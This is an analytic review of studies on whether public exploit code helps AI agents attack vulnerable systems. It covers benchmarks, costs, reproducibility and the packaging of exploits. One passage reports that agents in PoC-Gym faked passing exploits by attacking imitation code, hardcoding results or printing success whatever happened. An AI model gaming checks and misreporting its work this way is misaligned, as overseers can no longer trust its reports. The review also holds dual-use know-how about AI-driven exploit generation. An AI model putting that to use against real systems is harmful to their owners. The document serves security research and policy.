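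A later GPT model had a similar problem. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several models in two harnesses on a set of hacking challenges worth up to 130 points. GPT-5.2 scored 55 in one and 74 in the other, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99 and 106. The harness where GPT-5.2 scored 55 ends the job whenever the model takes a turn without using a tool. On some challenges, GPT-5.2 stopped after about 20 of its 100 allowed rounds.

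GPT-5's low score is therefore weak evidence about how much skill an attacker needs. The 4-billion-parameter model's high score is stronger evidence, because a bad fit can't explain a success. It shows that a small model with a good harness and a library of exploits can compromise many vulnerable servers, but not how much the harness and the library each contributed.

### Experiments that give or withhold the PoC

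Two experiments from 2026 came closer to isolating the effect of exploit code. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 70 vulnerable web systems from Vulhub and a similar collection. They tested two agents, each on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Pro, with and without a knowledge base of verified PoC templates.

If an agent failed to identify the vulnerability, the researchers named it before the agent tried to exploit the system, so even agents without the templates knew which flaw to attack. Real attackers are in much the same position when a vulnerability is public but nobody has published an exploit for it.

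The four combinations of agent and model succeeded in 151 of 280 cases (54%) without the templates and 210 (75%) with them. The gain was 21 percentage points overall and between 20 and 23 for each combination. The researchers then ran five agents on Gemini 3 Pro against 50 of the systems. All five did better with the templates, but the gain ranged from 8 to 24 points, so it depends heavily on the agent even when the model and exploits are the same.

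The knowledge base also helped agents find the vulnerability, raising the share of systems on which they named the right one by themselves by 23 to 41 percentage points. An attacker who has to find the vulnerability as well as exploit it would therefore probably gain more than 21 points. Some of that gain would come from the software version information in the knowledge base rather than from the exploit code.

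Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the machine. Agents had to turn known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels into exploit primitives, which are basic abilities such as reading or overwriting protected memory. Attackers combine primitives to take over a machine, so success in this test falls short of a full compromise.

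The researchers tried 11 pairings of a coding agent with a model on 45 tasks, with one attempt at each. Every agent got a description of the vulnerability and the fix. In one condition it also got a PoC. The success rate was 37 out of 495 (7.5%) without the PoC and 113 out of 495 (22.8%) with it, an uplift of about 15 points. Very different gains lie behind this average:

| Coding agent and model | Tasks solved without PoC, out of 45 | With PoC | Gain in percentage points |
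|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 15 | 31 | 36 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 24 | 38 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6 | 19 | 29 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 16 | 27 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| The five weakest pairings | 0 each | 0 to 2 each | 0 to 4 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because results vary between runs. When Jang and colleagues ran the Linux tasks five times using GPT-5.4 with the PoCs, the agent solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 tasks per run. But the stronger agents clearly gained far more than the weaker ones, whereas the weaker ones would be expected to gain the most if exploit code simply substituted for skill.

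The likely reason is that these PoCs weren't ready to run. Many tasks set a random target, such as writing a particular value to a particular place in memory, so the agent had to understand the PoC well enough to adapt it. TermiAgent's exploits came packaged with instructions and needed much less work. A nearly finished exploit can help even a weak model, but a rough one mainly helps models that can finish it. That would explain why the two experiments had different results, although neither gave the same agents the same exploit in both forms.

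The PoCs made it easier for agents to trigger the flaws. On the Linux tasks, they also helped the strongest agent, Opus 4.6, control the result after triggering a flaw. Without a PoC, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel fault in 21 of the 25 tasks but achieved the required primitive in only 14. A PoC showed how to arrange the memory and in what order to act, and with that help it solved 23.

All the flaws in this test were public, so the models may have seen some of the exploits in training, which would make the measured uplift too small. The agents had no web search, so they couldn't look the exploits up during the test.

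*ExploitGym* (2026), another benchmark, allows finer comparisons because testers can separately provide or withhold a bug's description, its fix and the input that triggers it. But an attempt fails if the agent only reproduces a known public exploit, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring what agents can build than what they gain from published attacks.

### What a description adds

The best-known figures on AI and public vulnerabilities are older, and they measure the effect of vulnerability descriptions, not exploit code. In *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had the CVE description and 7% when it didn't.

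The agent's success rate was 87% with the CVE descriptions and 7% without them, because without a description it had to find the flaw before it could attack. CVE descriptions are public, so withholding exploit code wouldn't lower an attacker's success rate from 87% to 7%. If the agent really worked from the descriptions alone, exploit code could have added at most 13 points on the 15 flaws tested.

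Newer models still do better when they are pointed to the right flaw. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems, all with Metasploit and other standard attack tools, on real web applications and simulated company networks. The best, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, found and exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities when given only the application's address. When the researchers also told it which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack, the rate rose to 33.0%.

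On the company networks, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3% when it had a map of the network and details of the weaknesses, including CVE numbers. These gains of 17 and 15 points are about as large as those from exploit code in the other experiments, although the researchers added no exploits. A real attacker also couldn't look up some of the hints, such as where to find leaked passwords, in a public catalogue.

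### Having an exploit and being able to use it

An agent can have the right exploit and still fail. Gioacchini and colleagues tested an autonomous agent on AutoPenBench's 11 real-world flaws, giving it a workstation with Metasploit, which had an exploit for each. The agent solved one task (about 9%) on its own and eight when working with a person. Metasploit therefore can't have added more than about 9 percentage points to the agent's success rate when it worked alone.

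In 2025, Mai and colleagues ran the benchmark's own agent on GPT-5, and it solved seven of the same 11. Part of the improvement may have come from the five tries they allowed, or from solutions in GPT-5's training data. But the exploits had been available all along, so most of the improvement probably came from a better model. An exploit collection can therefore help an agent more as models improve, at least until the models can do the same work without it.

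Exploit code also has to match the target. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six agents, all running on the same DeepSeek model, and four of them then scored higher. The largest change was in an agent called Cruiser, which went from 42 to 57 out of 130. The other two scored 4 and 6 points lower. The researchers ran each challenge only twice, so the smaller changes could easily be chance.

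Judging from the logs, the knowledge bases seem to have helped so little for two reasons. Most of the agents rarely consulted them, and when they did, the material often didn't fit the challenge and misled them. Cruiser, for instance, relied too heavily on a list of example passwords and got stuck at login pages. Without the list, it found the right passwords by itself.

These knowledge bases mostly held general attack material, so the results aren't good evidence against uplift from exploits for specific flaws. In this study, the agent CyberStrikeAI scored 6 points lower with its own knowledge base than without one, but in the study by Yu and colleagues, its success rate rose by at least 20 percentage points when it had verified PoC templates for known vulnerabilities.

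One of Peng and colleagues' challenges tested a known CVE in the Apache web server. The agents identified the CVE in 25 of 30 runs but succeeded in only 8. One agent had a PoC for this flaw and succeeded in both its runs, then failed after the researchers removed its knowledge base. The other agents succeeded in 6 of 28 runs. Two runs are too few to estimate how much the PoC helped, but the logs show that it supplied the step at which most of the other agents failed.

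Stronger models needed less help with this challenge. One agent solved it in only one of two runs with the DeepSeek model, but fairly reliably with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Liu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 did not need a public exploit collection to compromise a vulnerable server program called ActiveMQ. In one run, it tried the collection, Metasploit, and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

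## Why does much public exploit code fail to run, and what does packaging change?

Published exploits often fail when other people run them. Some need old software that is hard to install, some come with sparse instructions, some work on only one version of the target, and some never worked. Packaging an exploit in a container solves the installation problem and can partly make up for sparse instructions. It doesn't repair broken code or change which version the target runs.

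### What goes missing between author and user

An exploit is reproducible if someone other than its author can make it work again in a rebuilt setting. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) had five experienced analysts try to trigger 368 memory flaws in Linux software, using the public reports on each. A crash counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than taking control of a machine.

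At first the analysts used only the information in the reports, filling gaps with standard settings. This took about 1,600 hours and reproduced 202 of the flaws (54.9%). They then spent another 2,000 hours debugging the failures, about 13 hours for each additional success, and brought the total to 353 (95.9%). *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as reproducing only 54.9% in over 3,600 hours, but that pairs the first stage's result with the time for both stages.

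For the 291 flaws that had CVE numbers, the analysts also compared different sources of information:

| Information used | Flaws covered | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SecurityTracker | 89 | 4 (4.5%) |
| Exploit-DB | 156 | 46 (29.5%) |
| Openwall | 153 | 67 (43.8%) |
| The five most-cited sites together | 287 | 126 (43.9%) |
| Every linked reference | 291 | 182 (62.5%) |
| Every linked reference, plus debugging | 291 | 276 (94.8%) |

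So even these analysts failed about 70% of the time when they had only an Exploit-DB page to work from.

Nearly all the reports left out how to install the vulnerable program, but the analysts could usually guess. Instructions for using the PoC were harder to guess. Among the 151 flaws they reproduced only after debugging, the obvious way of running the PoC was wrong in 74 cases, the standard installation was wrong in 43, and the PoC itself was missing or faulty in 38. (Some had more than one problem.) One flaw in the programming language PHP, for example, appeared only if PHP had been installed with an optional graphics library. The analysts also corrected errors in 33 PoC files, from typos to missing pieces that took days or weeks to recreate.

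*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps across many more kinds of flaw. The researchers collected 470,921 PoC reports from 13 sites. Only 58% explained how to trigger the flaw, and fewer than 1% described how to tell whether the attempt had worked. The researchers then tried to reproduce 150 CVEs. They succeeded with 42 (28%) using the reports alone and eventually with 118 (78.7%). Of the 83 PoCs that came as code, 34 worked immediately, compared with 8 of the 67 that described manual steps.

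The researchers used ChatGPT to rescue 49 of the 76 CVEs that they recovered after a first failure. It filled in missing details, diagnosed error messages or, in three cases, rewrote the exploit to avoid outdated software. The other 27 needed only details from other reports on the same flaw. The model was GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

These success rates are a poor guide to how often the same code would work in an attack. In 22 of the 32 cases that never worked, the researchers couldn't set up the vulnerable program, often because nobody distributed the old version any more. Attackers don't have that problem, because their victims have already installed the vulnerable version. But attackers can't see how a victim has configured the program or debug it when an exploit fails, and many need an exploit that does more than crash the program.

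### Code that never worked

A patient reader can often fill gaps in a real exploit, but many new GitHub repositories don't contain one. According to Peterson, the repositories that VulnCheck's reviewers rejected in 2026 were most often empty placeholders, AI-written summaries or scripts that only check for a flaw, followed by fake exploits written by AI.

Fake PoCs tend to follow publicity. After a researcher released a real PoC for a flaw in libssh2, a library for secure connections, VulnCheck found an AI-written repository that padded the flaw's official description into a long page. Its code looked plausible at a glance but left out a step that any real attack on the flaw needs. Peterson suggests that people post such repositories to gain attention, pad a résumé or spread disinformation.

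A smaller number of public exploits are traps. Someone copied VulnCheck's own scanner for a flaw in Juniper network equipment, added code that downloads malware, and uploaded the result to GitHub. The download address also appeared in reports on a campaign that wiped victims' disks. Someone rushing to test their own equipment could have run it. GitHub has removed almost every malicious repository that VulnCheck reported, usually within a week.

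VulnCheck's acceptance rate for 2026 is about 45%, but it doesn't measure the share of public exploits that work. VulnCheck rejects some useful code, such as genuine vulnerability-checking scripts and copies of other people's exploits, and a repository can contain a real exploit that won't run on someone else's computer. The rate also covers only GitHub, which supplies 14–20% of the exploit code VulnCheck tracks in a given year.

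Few GitHub users bookmark the fakes, which suggests that they don't fool many people. Software may be more likely to accept them. Peterson says many commercial security products import GitHub PoCs as signs of risk without checking them, so a fake can make a flaw look more urgent than it is.

### AI-written exploits that pass their own tests

An author who tests an AI-written exploit can still publish one that doesn't work if the test is weak. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. To pass, an exploit had to run without errors and print a success message. The agent was supposed to allow that message only after checking for a real effect. In most runs, the exploit also had to reach a point in the program that an earlier analysis had identified.

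Of 338 runs, 116 produced an exploit that passed. The researchers then automatically traced which parts of the program each exploit had used and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable code, so 44% of the passes were false. Even some of the 65 may not be real exploits, because a program can run its vulnerable code without being exploited.

False passes were more common when the test was easier. Without the requirement to reach a particular point, 52 of 60 runs passed, but 30 of those 52 (58%) never reached the vulnerable code. With the requirement, 64 of 278 runs passed, and 21 of those 64 (33%) were false. The agents in the second group also had hints about the route through the program, so the stricter test may not fully explain the lower share of false passes.

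When the researchers read the false passes, they found that some agents had written their own imitation of the vulnerable code and attacked that. Others had put the expected result into the script, printed a success message whatever happened, or used a feature of the program in the normal way and called it an attack. All the models date from 2025, so the rate may be different for current ones.

Other systems use stricter tests. *Ulysses* (2026), which has AI write exploits for web applications, counts an exploit as successful only after observing its effect. An exploit could still produce the right effect through a different flaw, so for known CVEs the system also checks that the attack matches the published flaw. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a second AI agent checks the first agent's work for fabricated shortcuts.

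An exploit can also pass a test legitimately and still be useless to an attacker. *Antiproof* (2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which triggers a flaw in an isolated test, from a proof of exploitability, which attacks a deployed system. The isolated test may use privileges an attacker wouldn't have, or leave out defences that would stop the attack on a real machine.

### Packaging the target

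A container can hold either the vulnerable program, as Vulhub's do, or the exploit, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

A packaged target lets a developer confirm a fix, or a security company test its detection rules, without having to find old software. Attackers can use it too, for example to let an AI agent practise before it attacks a real server.

Containers use few enough computing resources that each student in a class can have one. In *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-based Cyber Range*, Nakata and Otsuka (2020) copied two deliberately vulnerable training machines into containers. They report that 99.3% of the vulnerabilities used in common training exercises still worked. They also report that the containers needed less than a tenth of the memory, processing power and storage of virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own complete operating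 systems.

That 99.3% depends on which flaws the exercises use. A container shares its host computer's kernel, so it can't supply an old, vulnerable one. To reproduce a kernel flaw in a container, a researcher would need a host with that flaw, and a successful exploit could then take over the host.

Containers can also stop working over time, because many download parts from elsewhere when someone builds them. Nguyen and colleagues tried an older tool called vultest and found that most of its vulnerable systems no longer worked, because the base images it relied on had become inaccessible. Vulhub depends on volunteers to keep its download links working.

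Nguyen and colleagues designed NICE to avoid both problems. It uses virtual machines, so each target has its own kernel. People share a short recipe that names the exact version of every component, instead of a large file containing the finished machine. NICE builds the machine from the recipe, runs a public exploit against it and checks the result.

The checks come from a fixed list, such as whether an ordinary user has gained full control or whether a secret file has leaked. This makes it harder for an AI agent to invent a test that its own exploit is bound to pass, as some agents did in PoC-Gym. People can also run the same recipe with the patched program, where the exploit should fail.

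NICE's public archive holds 56 flaws, three of them in the kernel. To see whether AI could add more, the researchers gave an inexpensive DeepSeek model 110 CVEs that already had public PoCs. It produced working recipes for 60 (54.5%), at an average cost of $0.73 per CVE attempted. The researchers checked 12 of the successes by hand and found them all genuine. Thirty-four attempts, including two of the successes, hit the 90-minute limit, so more time might have raised the total.

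None of the 110 flaws were in the kernel or other core system software, which are usually harder to rebuild. NICE is also limited to Linux and can't reproduce hardware flaws.

### Packaging the exploit

Metasploit's contributors package exploits by hand and can't keep up with the number published on GitHub. Mai and colleagues found that Metasploit covers only about half as many recent remote-control flaws as GitHub does. To use the exploits Metasploit lacks, they wrote software that automatically packages GitHub exploits for TermiAgent.

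They began with 6,514 repositories that matched such flaws. After removing those that attacked Windows programs, needed a person to operate them or contained no runnable program, they had 2,185 left. Their software turned 1,378 of these into packages. Scripts made up about 89% of the exploits it tried to package, and it succeeded with 63.5% of the scripts, taking an average of 84 seconds each.

The researchers describe all 1,378 as containers, but the success rates they report for each type imply that about 1,159 are. The other 219 or so are written instructions for exploits that need no special software, such as a single command.

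A package can also install without errors and then fail to exploit the target. The researchers picked one exploit for each of the 30 CVEs in their benchmark and tested it by hand on a vulnerable target. Nineteen worked (63.3%). With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 78%.

The rate for the whole library is probably lower, because the 30 CVEs are well-supported flaws. The software could package 89% of the repositories for them, compared with 63.5% of scripts in general. Even if 63.3% of all packages worked, only about 40% of the original scripts would be both packaged and working.

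Complexity caused some of the remaining failures. The software had trouble with very large or disorganised code and with exploits that need a graphical interface or extra network services that somebody has to set up. Better models could probably package many of these exploits.

A container can't remove obstacles on the victim's side. The victim may run a different version of the software, have an unusual configuration or use a defence that blocks the attack. Packaging also does little for most kernel exploits, because the attacker has to get into the victim's machine by some other route and run them there.

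But an attacker needs only one working exploit for each flaw. The 30 CVEs had 231 GitHub repositories, an average of nearly eight each, so an agent that hits a broken package may have several others to try. Despite the failures, the packaged exploits raised TermiAgent's success rate by about 15 percentage points.

### Does friction protect defenders?

If attackers waste time on broken and badly documented exploits, then cleaning up those exploits removes some protection. This is most plausible for attackers who can't debug code, and in the first days after a fix is released, when most systems are still unpatched. Some people already apply the same reasoning to whether an exploit should be published at all. Dang and colleagues list fear of abuse among the reasons security vendors may keep PoCs private.

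Defenders face the same difficulty. Developers reproduce a flaw to find its cause and write a fix, and security companies do so to judge the danger to their customers. When they can't reproduce it, they may ignore the report. Mu and colleagues recall a Facebook user who reported a flaw that let people post on anyone's timeline. Facebook's engineers dismissed the report for lack of detail until somebody used the flaw to post on the chief executive's timeline.

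Defenders probably spend more total effort than attackers on getting public exploit code to run. An attacker who gets an exploit working once can use it on thousands of victims, while many companies may each repeat the same work to test their own systems. An attacker can also give up on an exploit that is hard to get working and try a different flaw, but a company has to deal with the flaws in the software it runs.

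The delay is also short for anyone with skill. Mu's analysts needed about 13 extra hours for each flaw whose exploit they got working after it first failed, while organisations in Kenna's data took 53 days on average to patch when the fix came out before the exploit. A delay of a day or two protects only the systems patched in that time.

A broken exploit used to stop unskilled attackers more often than it delayed them. That protection is shrinking as AI models get better at repairing code, although none of these studies observed whether real attackers gave up or carried on.

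The case for packaging vulnerable software as a target is stronger than the case for packaging exploits. Mu's analysts spent more time setting up vulnerable software than on any other part of the job. A packaged target spares defenders that work but saves attackers much less, because their victims already run the software.

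## If agents can write exploits themselves, does public code still matter?

Public exploit code still helps some attackers, mainly those with weak models, those whom stronger models refuse to help, and those in a hurry. One argument against holding it back is that an AI agent can rebuild it from the fix, or even from a short description of the flaw. Agents can already do this for many simple flaws for a few dollars, but flaws in browsers and operating systems are much harder. In tests from May and June 2026 that gave agents the fix, the strongest model built working exploits for 38% to 51% of these harder flaws, and most other models built hardly any.

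The argument concerns the second term in the formula for uplift, which is the attacker's chance of success without the public code. The higher that chance, the less the code can add:

$$\text{uplift} \le 1 - P(\text{compromise without the public code})$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without public exploit code can gain at most 10 percentage points from having it. One that succeeds 40% of the time could gain up to 60, but it may gain much less, because public code can fail too. Most experiments on rebuilding exploits measure only the success rate without the code, so they show the maximum possible uplift but not the actual uplift.

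### Rebuilding exploits from CVE entries

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* presents CVE-GENIE, a system that tries to produce a working PoC from a CVE entry. It downloads the vulnerable version of the program and gathers whatever the entry links to, such as the fix, security advisories and any published PoC. One set of agents then installs the program, a second writes the exploit, and a third writes a test that runs the exploit and checks its effect. Reviewing agents check each stage for shortcuts, such as attacking a mock-up instead of the real program.

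CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE, under tight limits of $5 and 45 minutes each. All 841 were published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training data for CVE-GENIE's two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, ended.

CVE-GENIE's harness was essential to this result. A single o3 agent with the same tools reproduced none of 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably. The researchers have made the harness public.

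Many attempts failed during installation, before the agents had anything to attack. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a similar system, breaks CVE-GENIE's failures down into 110 failed installations, 198 attempts that ran out of time or money, and 52 other errors. The CVE-GENIE team reports that about two fifths of the attempts that ran out of money got stuck on installation. Together, these make roughly 175 installation failures out of 413 unsuccessful CVEs. Attackers don't face that obstacle, so the 51% may understate how many exploits the agents could have written. But the 51% also includes PoCs that only trigger the flaw and are far from ready to run.

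### What agents lose without a PoC

To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed parts of it for the same 15 easy flaws:

| Information given | Flaws reproduced, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 |
| No advisory or PoC | 11 |
| No patch | 10 |
| Description only | 9 |

The agents could still reproduce 60% of these flaws from a description alone. Without the advisories and PoCs, they reproduced four fewer, mostly because they had trouble installing the program or checking the result rather than writing the exploit. Advisories often include version numbers and settings, so removing only the exploit code would probably have had a smaller effect.

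Fifteen flaws are too few to rank the types of information, because the differences between 11, 10 and 9 could easily be chance. The researchers chose flaws that CVE-GENIE had repeatedly reproduced with full information, so the 15 out of 15 result was guaranteed. A missing PoC might matter more on harder flaws.

Missing information also raised the cost. In a separate case, CVE-GENIE reproduced a crash in sqlparse, a Python library, in nine minutes for $0.67. It didn't have the advisory or PoC, but the public fix included a test that closely resembled the PoC. With only the description, CVE-GENIE failed once and then succeeded. The two attempts took 20 minutes and cost $4.50 in total.

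The run on 841 CVEs allows a larger but less controlled comparison. Adding up its results for the 25 most common categories of flaw gives 178 of 319 CVEs reproduced with a PoC (56%) and 117 of 271 without one (43%). Some CVEs may belong to more than one category and so be counted twice. The gap of about 13 points is close to the 15 to 21 points in the experiments that gave or withheld exploit code, but the two groups here contain different flaws, and those with a PoC may be easier to reproduce. The gap also varies by category. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, the rate was 46% with or without a PoC. For flaws that expose private information, 15 of 20 were reproduced with a PoC and 5 of 23 without.

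The researchers also write that 231 of the 428 reproduced CVEs (54%) had no PoC, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. They report that about 49% of the 841 CVEs, or roughly 412, lacked a PoC. CVE-GENIE would then have reproduced 56% of the CVEs without a PoC and only 46% of those with one, the reverse of the pattern in the breakdown. The numbers would fit much better if the 231 were the CVEs with a PoC, so the text may have swapped the two groups. Either way, the 231 figure is poor evidence that agents do just as well without exploit code.

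### From a patch to a working exploit

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models can work out a flaw from its fix and write an exploit for it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they turned off the models' safeguards for the test. The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

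Each model had three attempts at 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and at 21 fixes for the Windows kernel. The models got each fix and the versions of the program before and after it, but no PoC and no internet access. For Windows, they also got Microsoft's short public advisory, but they had to work from the compiled program because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

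| | Firefox, 18 flaws | Windows, 21 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Crashes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| All of Mythos Preview's crashes | About 3 hours | Within 6 hours |

To count as working, a Firefox exploit had to run the attacker's code in a stand-alone copy of the engine, which is usually only the first step in an attack on a real browser. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine, so a real attacker would first need access to such an account.

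Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour, and the slowest of the eight took about 12 hours. The 18 Windows crashes cost $2,200 in total, about $120 each. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. This is somewhat stronger than their figures support, because Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set, and its Windows exploits cost more than a few thousand dollars.

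However, the test is good evidence that a fix can give attackers a head start over users. Firefox's source code is public, and the typical fix in the test had been visible in it for 19 days before Mozilla released a version containing it. An attacker with a model as good as Mythos Preview could have had some of the exploits long before users could install the fixes. Keeping a PoC secret during those 19 days wouldn't have stopped that attacker.

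Weaker models struggled to exploit Windows flaws without a PoC. In the kernel tests by Jang and colleagues, agents succeeded in 3 of 220 attempts on Windows flaws without a PoC and in 33 of 220 with one. The best pairing, which used Opus 4.6, went from 1 of 20 to 8 of 20. Mythos Preview, without a PoC, exploited about the same share of its Windows flaws as that pairing did with one. The comparison is loose because the flaws differed and Mythos Preview had more attempts but a harder goal. Still, it suggests that a better model can make up for a missing PoC.

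*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between models on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Given the fix and the vulnerable version, Mythos Preview got its own code to run in 21 of 41 cases. No other model did so in the same harness. The only other model to succeed on the benchmark's scoreboard did so in two cases, using a private harness.

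At least one of the V8 flaws dates from 2023, so Mythos Preview may have seen public exploits for some of them in training. Copying can't explain all its successes, though. The known exploits for that 2023 flaw were unreliable, but Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time and used a plan that one of the benchmark's creators had considered and rejected as too complex.

### Starting from a crash

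Many public PoCs only crash the program, so their value to an attacker depends on whether an agent can turn the crash into a working exploit. *ExploitGym* tested this by giving agents a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix, and two hours to write an exploit that ran their own code. The 898 tasks covered ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The researchers first turned off standard defences, then turned them back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

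| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Cost per exploit, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $1,400 |

(The costs are each model's estimated total spending on all 898 tasks divided by its number of exploits.)

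Some of these flaws may be impossible to exploit, so nobody could expect a score near 898. All the runs together, including some that lasted six hours, solved 239 tasks. The weaker models solved very few of those 239, even though they started with a working crash. A crash-only PoC therefore seems to add little for a weak model, which can rarely do the hardest part, turning the crash into an exploit.

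The stronger agents also often broke in through a flaw other than the one they were given. GPT-5.5 ran its own code in 210 tasks, and in 90 of them it used a different flaw. An attacker usually doesn't care which flaw works, so keeping the exploit for one flaw secret may achieve little if an agent can find others in the same program. This probably applies most to old, unpatched software like the versions in the benchmark.

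### Cheaper and older models

Weak models depend much more on the information they receive. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write PoCs for 100 flaws in web applications. With only a description, each model succeeded on 8. With the fix as well, GPT-4o succeeded on 13 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20. With the source files that the fix had changed, GPT-4o succeeded on 21 and DeepSeek-R1 on 34.

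When the researchers gave the models more of the surrounding code and let them learn from failed attempts, the success rates rose to 68% and 72%. So even models that are now well out of date could write PoCs for most of these web flaws, once someone had built the right support around them.

Anyday Security, a company that offers AI-written exploits to defenders, makes a more recent claim in *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026). It gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, the advisory and fix for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. The company reports getting at least a reproducible crash on more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. It also reports that 80% of the working exploits were for flaws with no public exploit.

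That would be a striking result for such a model, but Anyday doesn't state how many of the 200 were working exploits and how many were only crashes, or exactly how many flaws it tried. The 80% is also less surprising than it sounds, because only 6.5% of CVEs in Kenna's data had a public exploit. If a model succeeded on flaws at random, more than 90% of them would have no public exploit to copy. Still, any success on a flaw with no public exploit is evidence that a model can work from the fix alone.

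Some of the models' skill may also come from published exploits. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on more than 4,500 CVEs and exploits for them, which were mostly rewritten versions of public code. The model's average score rose from 6.6 to 9.4 out of 26 on flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. On path traversal flaws, which let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder, the score fell from 13.5 to 10.2.

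This is weak evidence, because another AI model graded the exploits by reading them and nobody ran them. But it points to a problem with the substitution argument. If models learn to write exploits partly from published ones, public code can matter even when the attacker's agent never downloads any. Withholding new exploits wouldn't undo this, since archives already hold tens of thousands.

### When a rumour is enough

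The boldest version of the argument is that attackers need neither the exploit nor the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain software for the programming language OCaml. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he describes a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml web library, that someone had reported to him privately.

Before studying the proposed fix, he asked his own AI agents to look for that type of problem in the code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related problems, and his agent had an exploit working against a test server in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly for review. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving probes that matched the flaw.

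Madhavapeddy concludes that an embargo no longer gives defenders much time, because an agent could learn where to look from a careless question on a mailing list. Willison (2026) and Schneier (2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*), two well-known writers on technology and security, repeated the argument with approval. Willison also quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking into. These figures fit the idea that people with agents can find flaws without being told much.

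The cohttp case supports part of this conclusion, since a rough hint was enough for one simple flaw in one library when the user was an expert who already knew the code. The probes are harder to interpret. Automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so the probes may have arrived ten minutes after the fix by coincidence. Comparing them with logs from the previous weeks would help settle this.

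Madhavapeddy also mentions marimo, a Python tool that attackers tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory, when no public PoC existed. But attackers were exploiting vulnerabilities without public code before agents existed, so this case doesn't show that the marimo attackers used AI.

A public fix can reveal a flaw even when its author doesn't publicly explain it. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how a researcher found that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. He posted a new patch openly but told only a closed list of security engineers what it was for. Someone else noticed the patch, realised what it meant and announced the flaw publicly.

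The rumour argument is therefore strongest for simple flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview had the exact fix for each Firefox and Windows flaw, not just a rumour, and still failed to exploit more than half of them.

### What a rebuilt exploit costs

Published costs range from a few dollars to a few thousand. They are comparable only as orders of magnitude because the targets, models and definitions of success differ.

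| Source | Task | Rough cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* | Trigger a flaw in open-source software, using all public information | A few dollars |
| Anyday | At least crash a browser or operating system, using the advisory and fix | Tens of dollars |
| Xiao and colleagues | Crash the Windows kernel, using the fix | About a hundred dollars |
| *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 | Turn a crash into a full exploit, with defences off | Hundreds of dollars |
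| Xiao and colleagues | Take full control of Windows, using the fix | Thousands of dollars |

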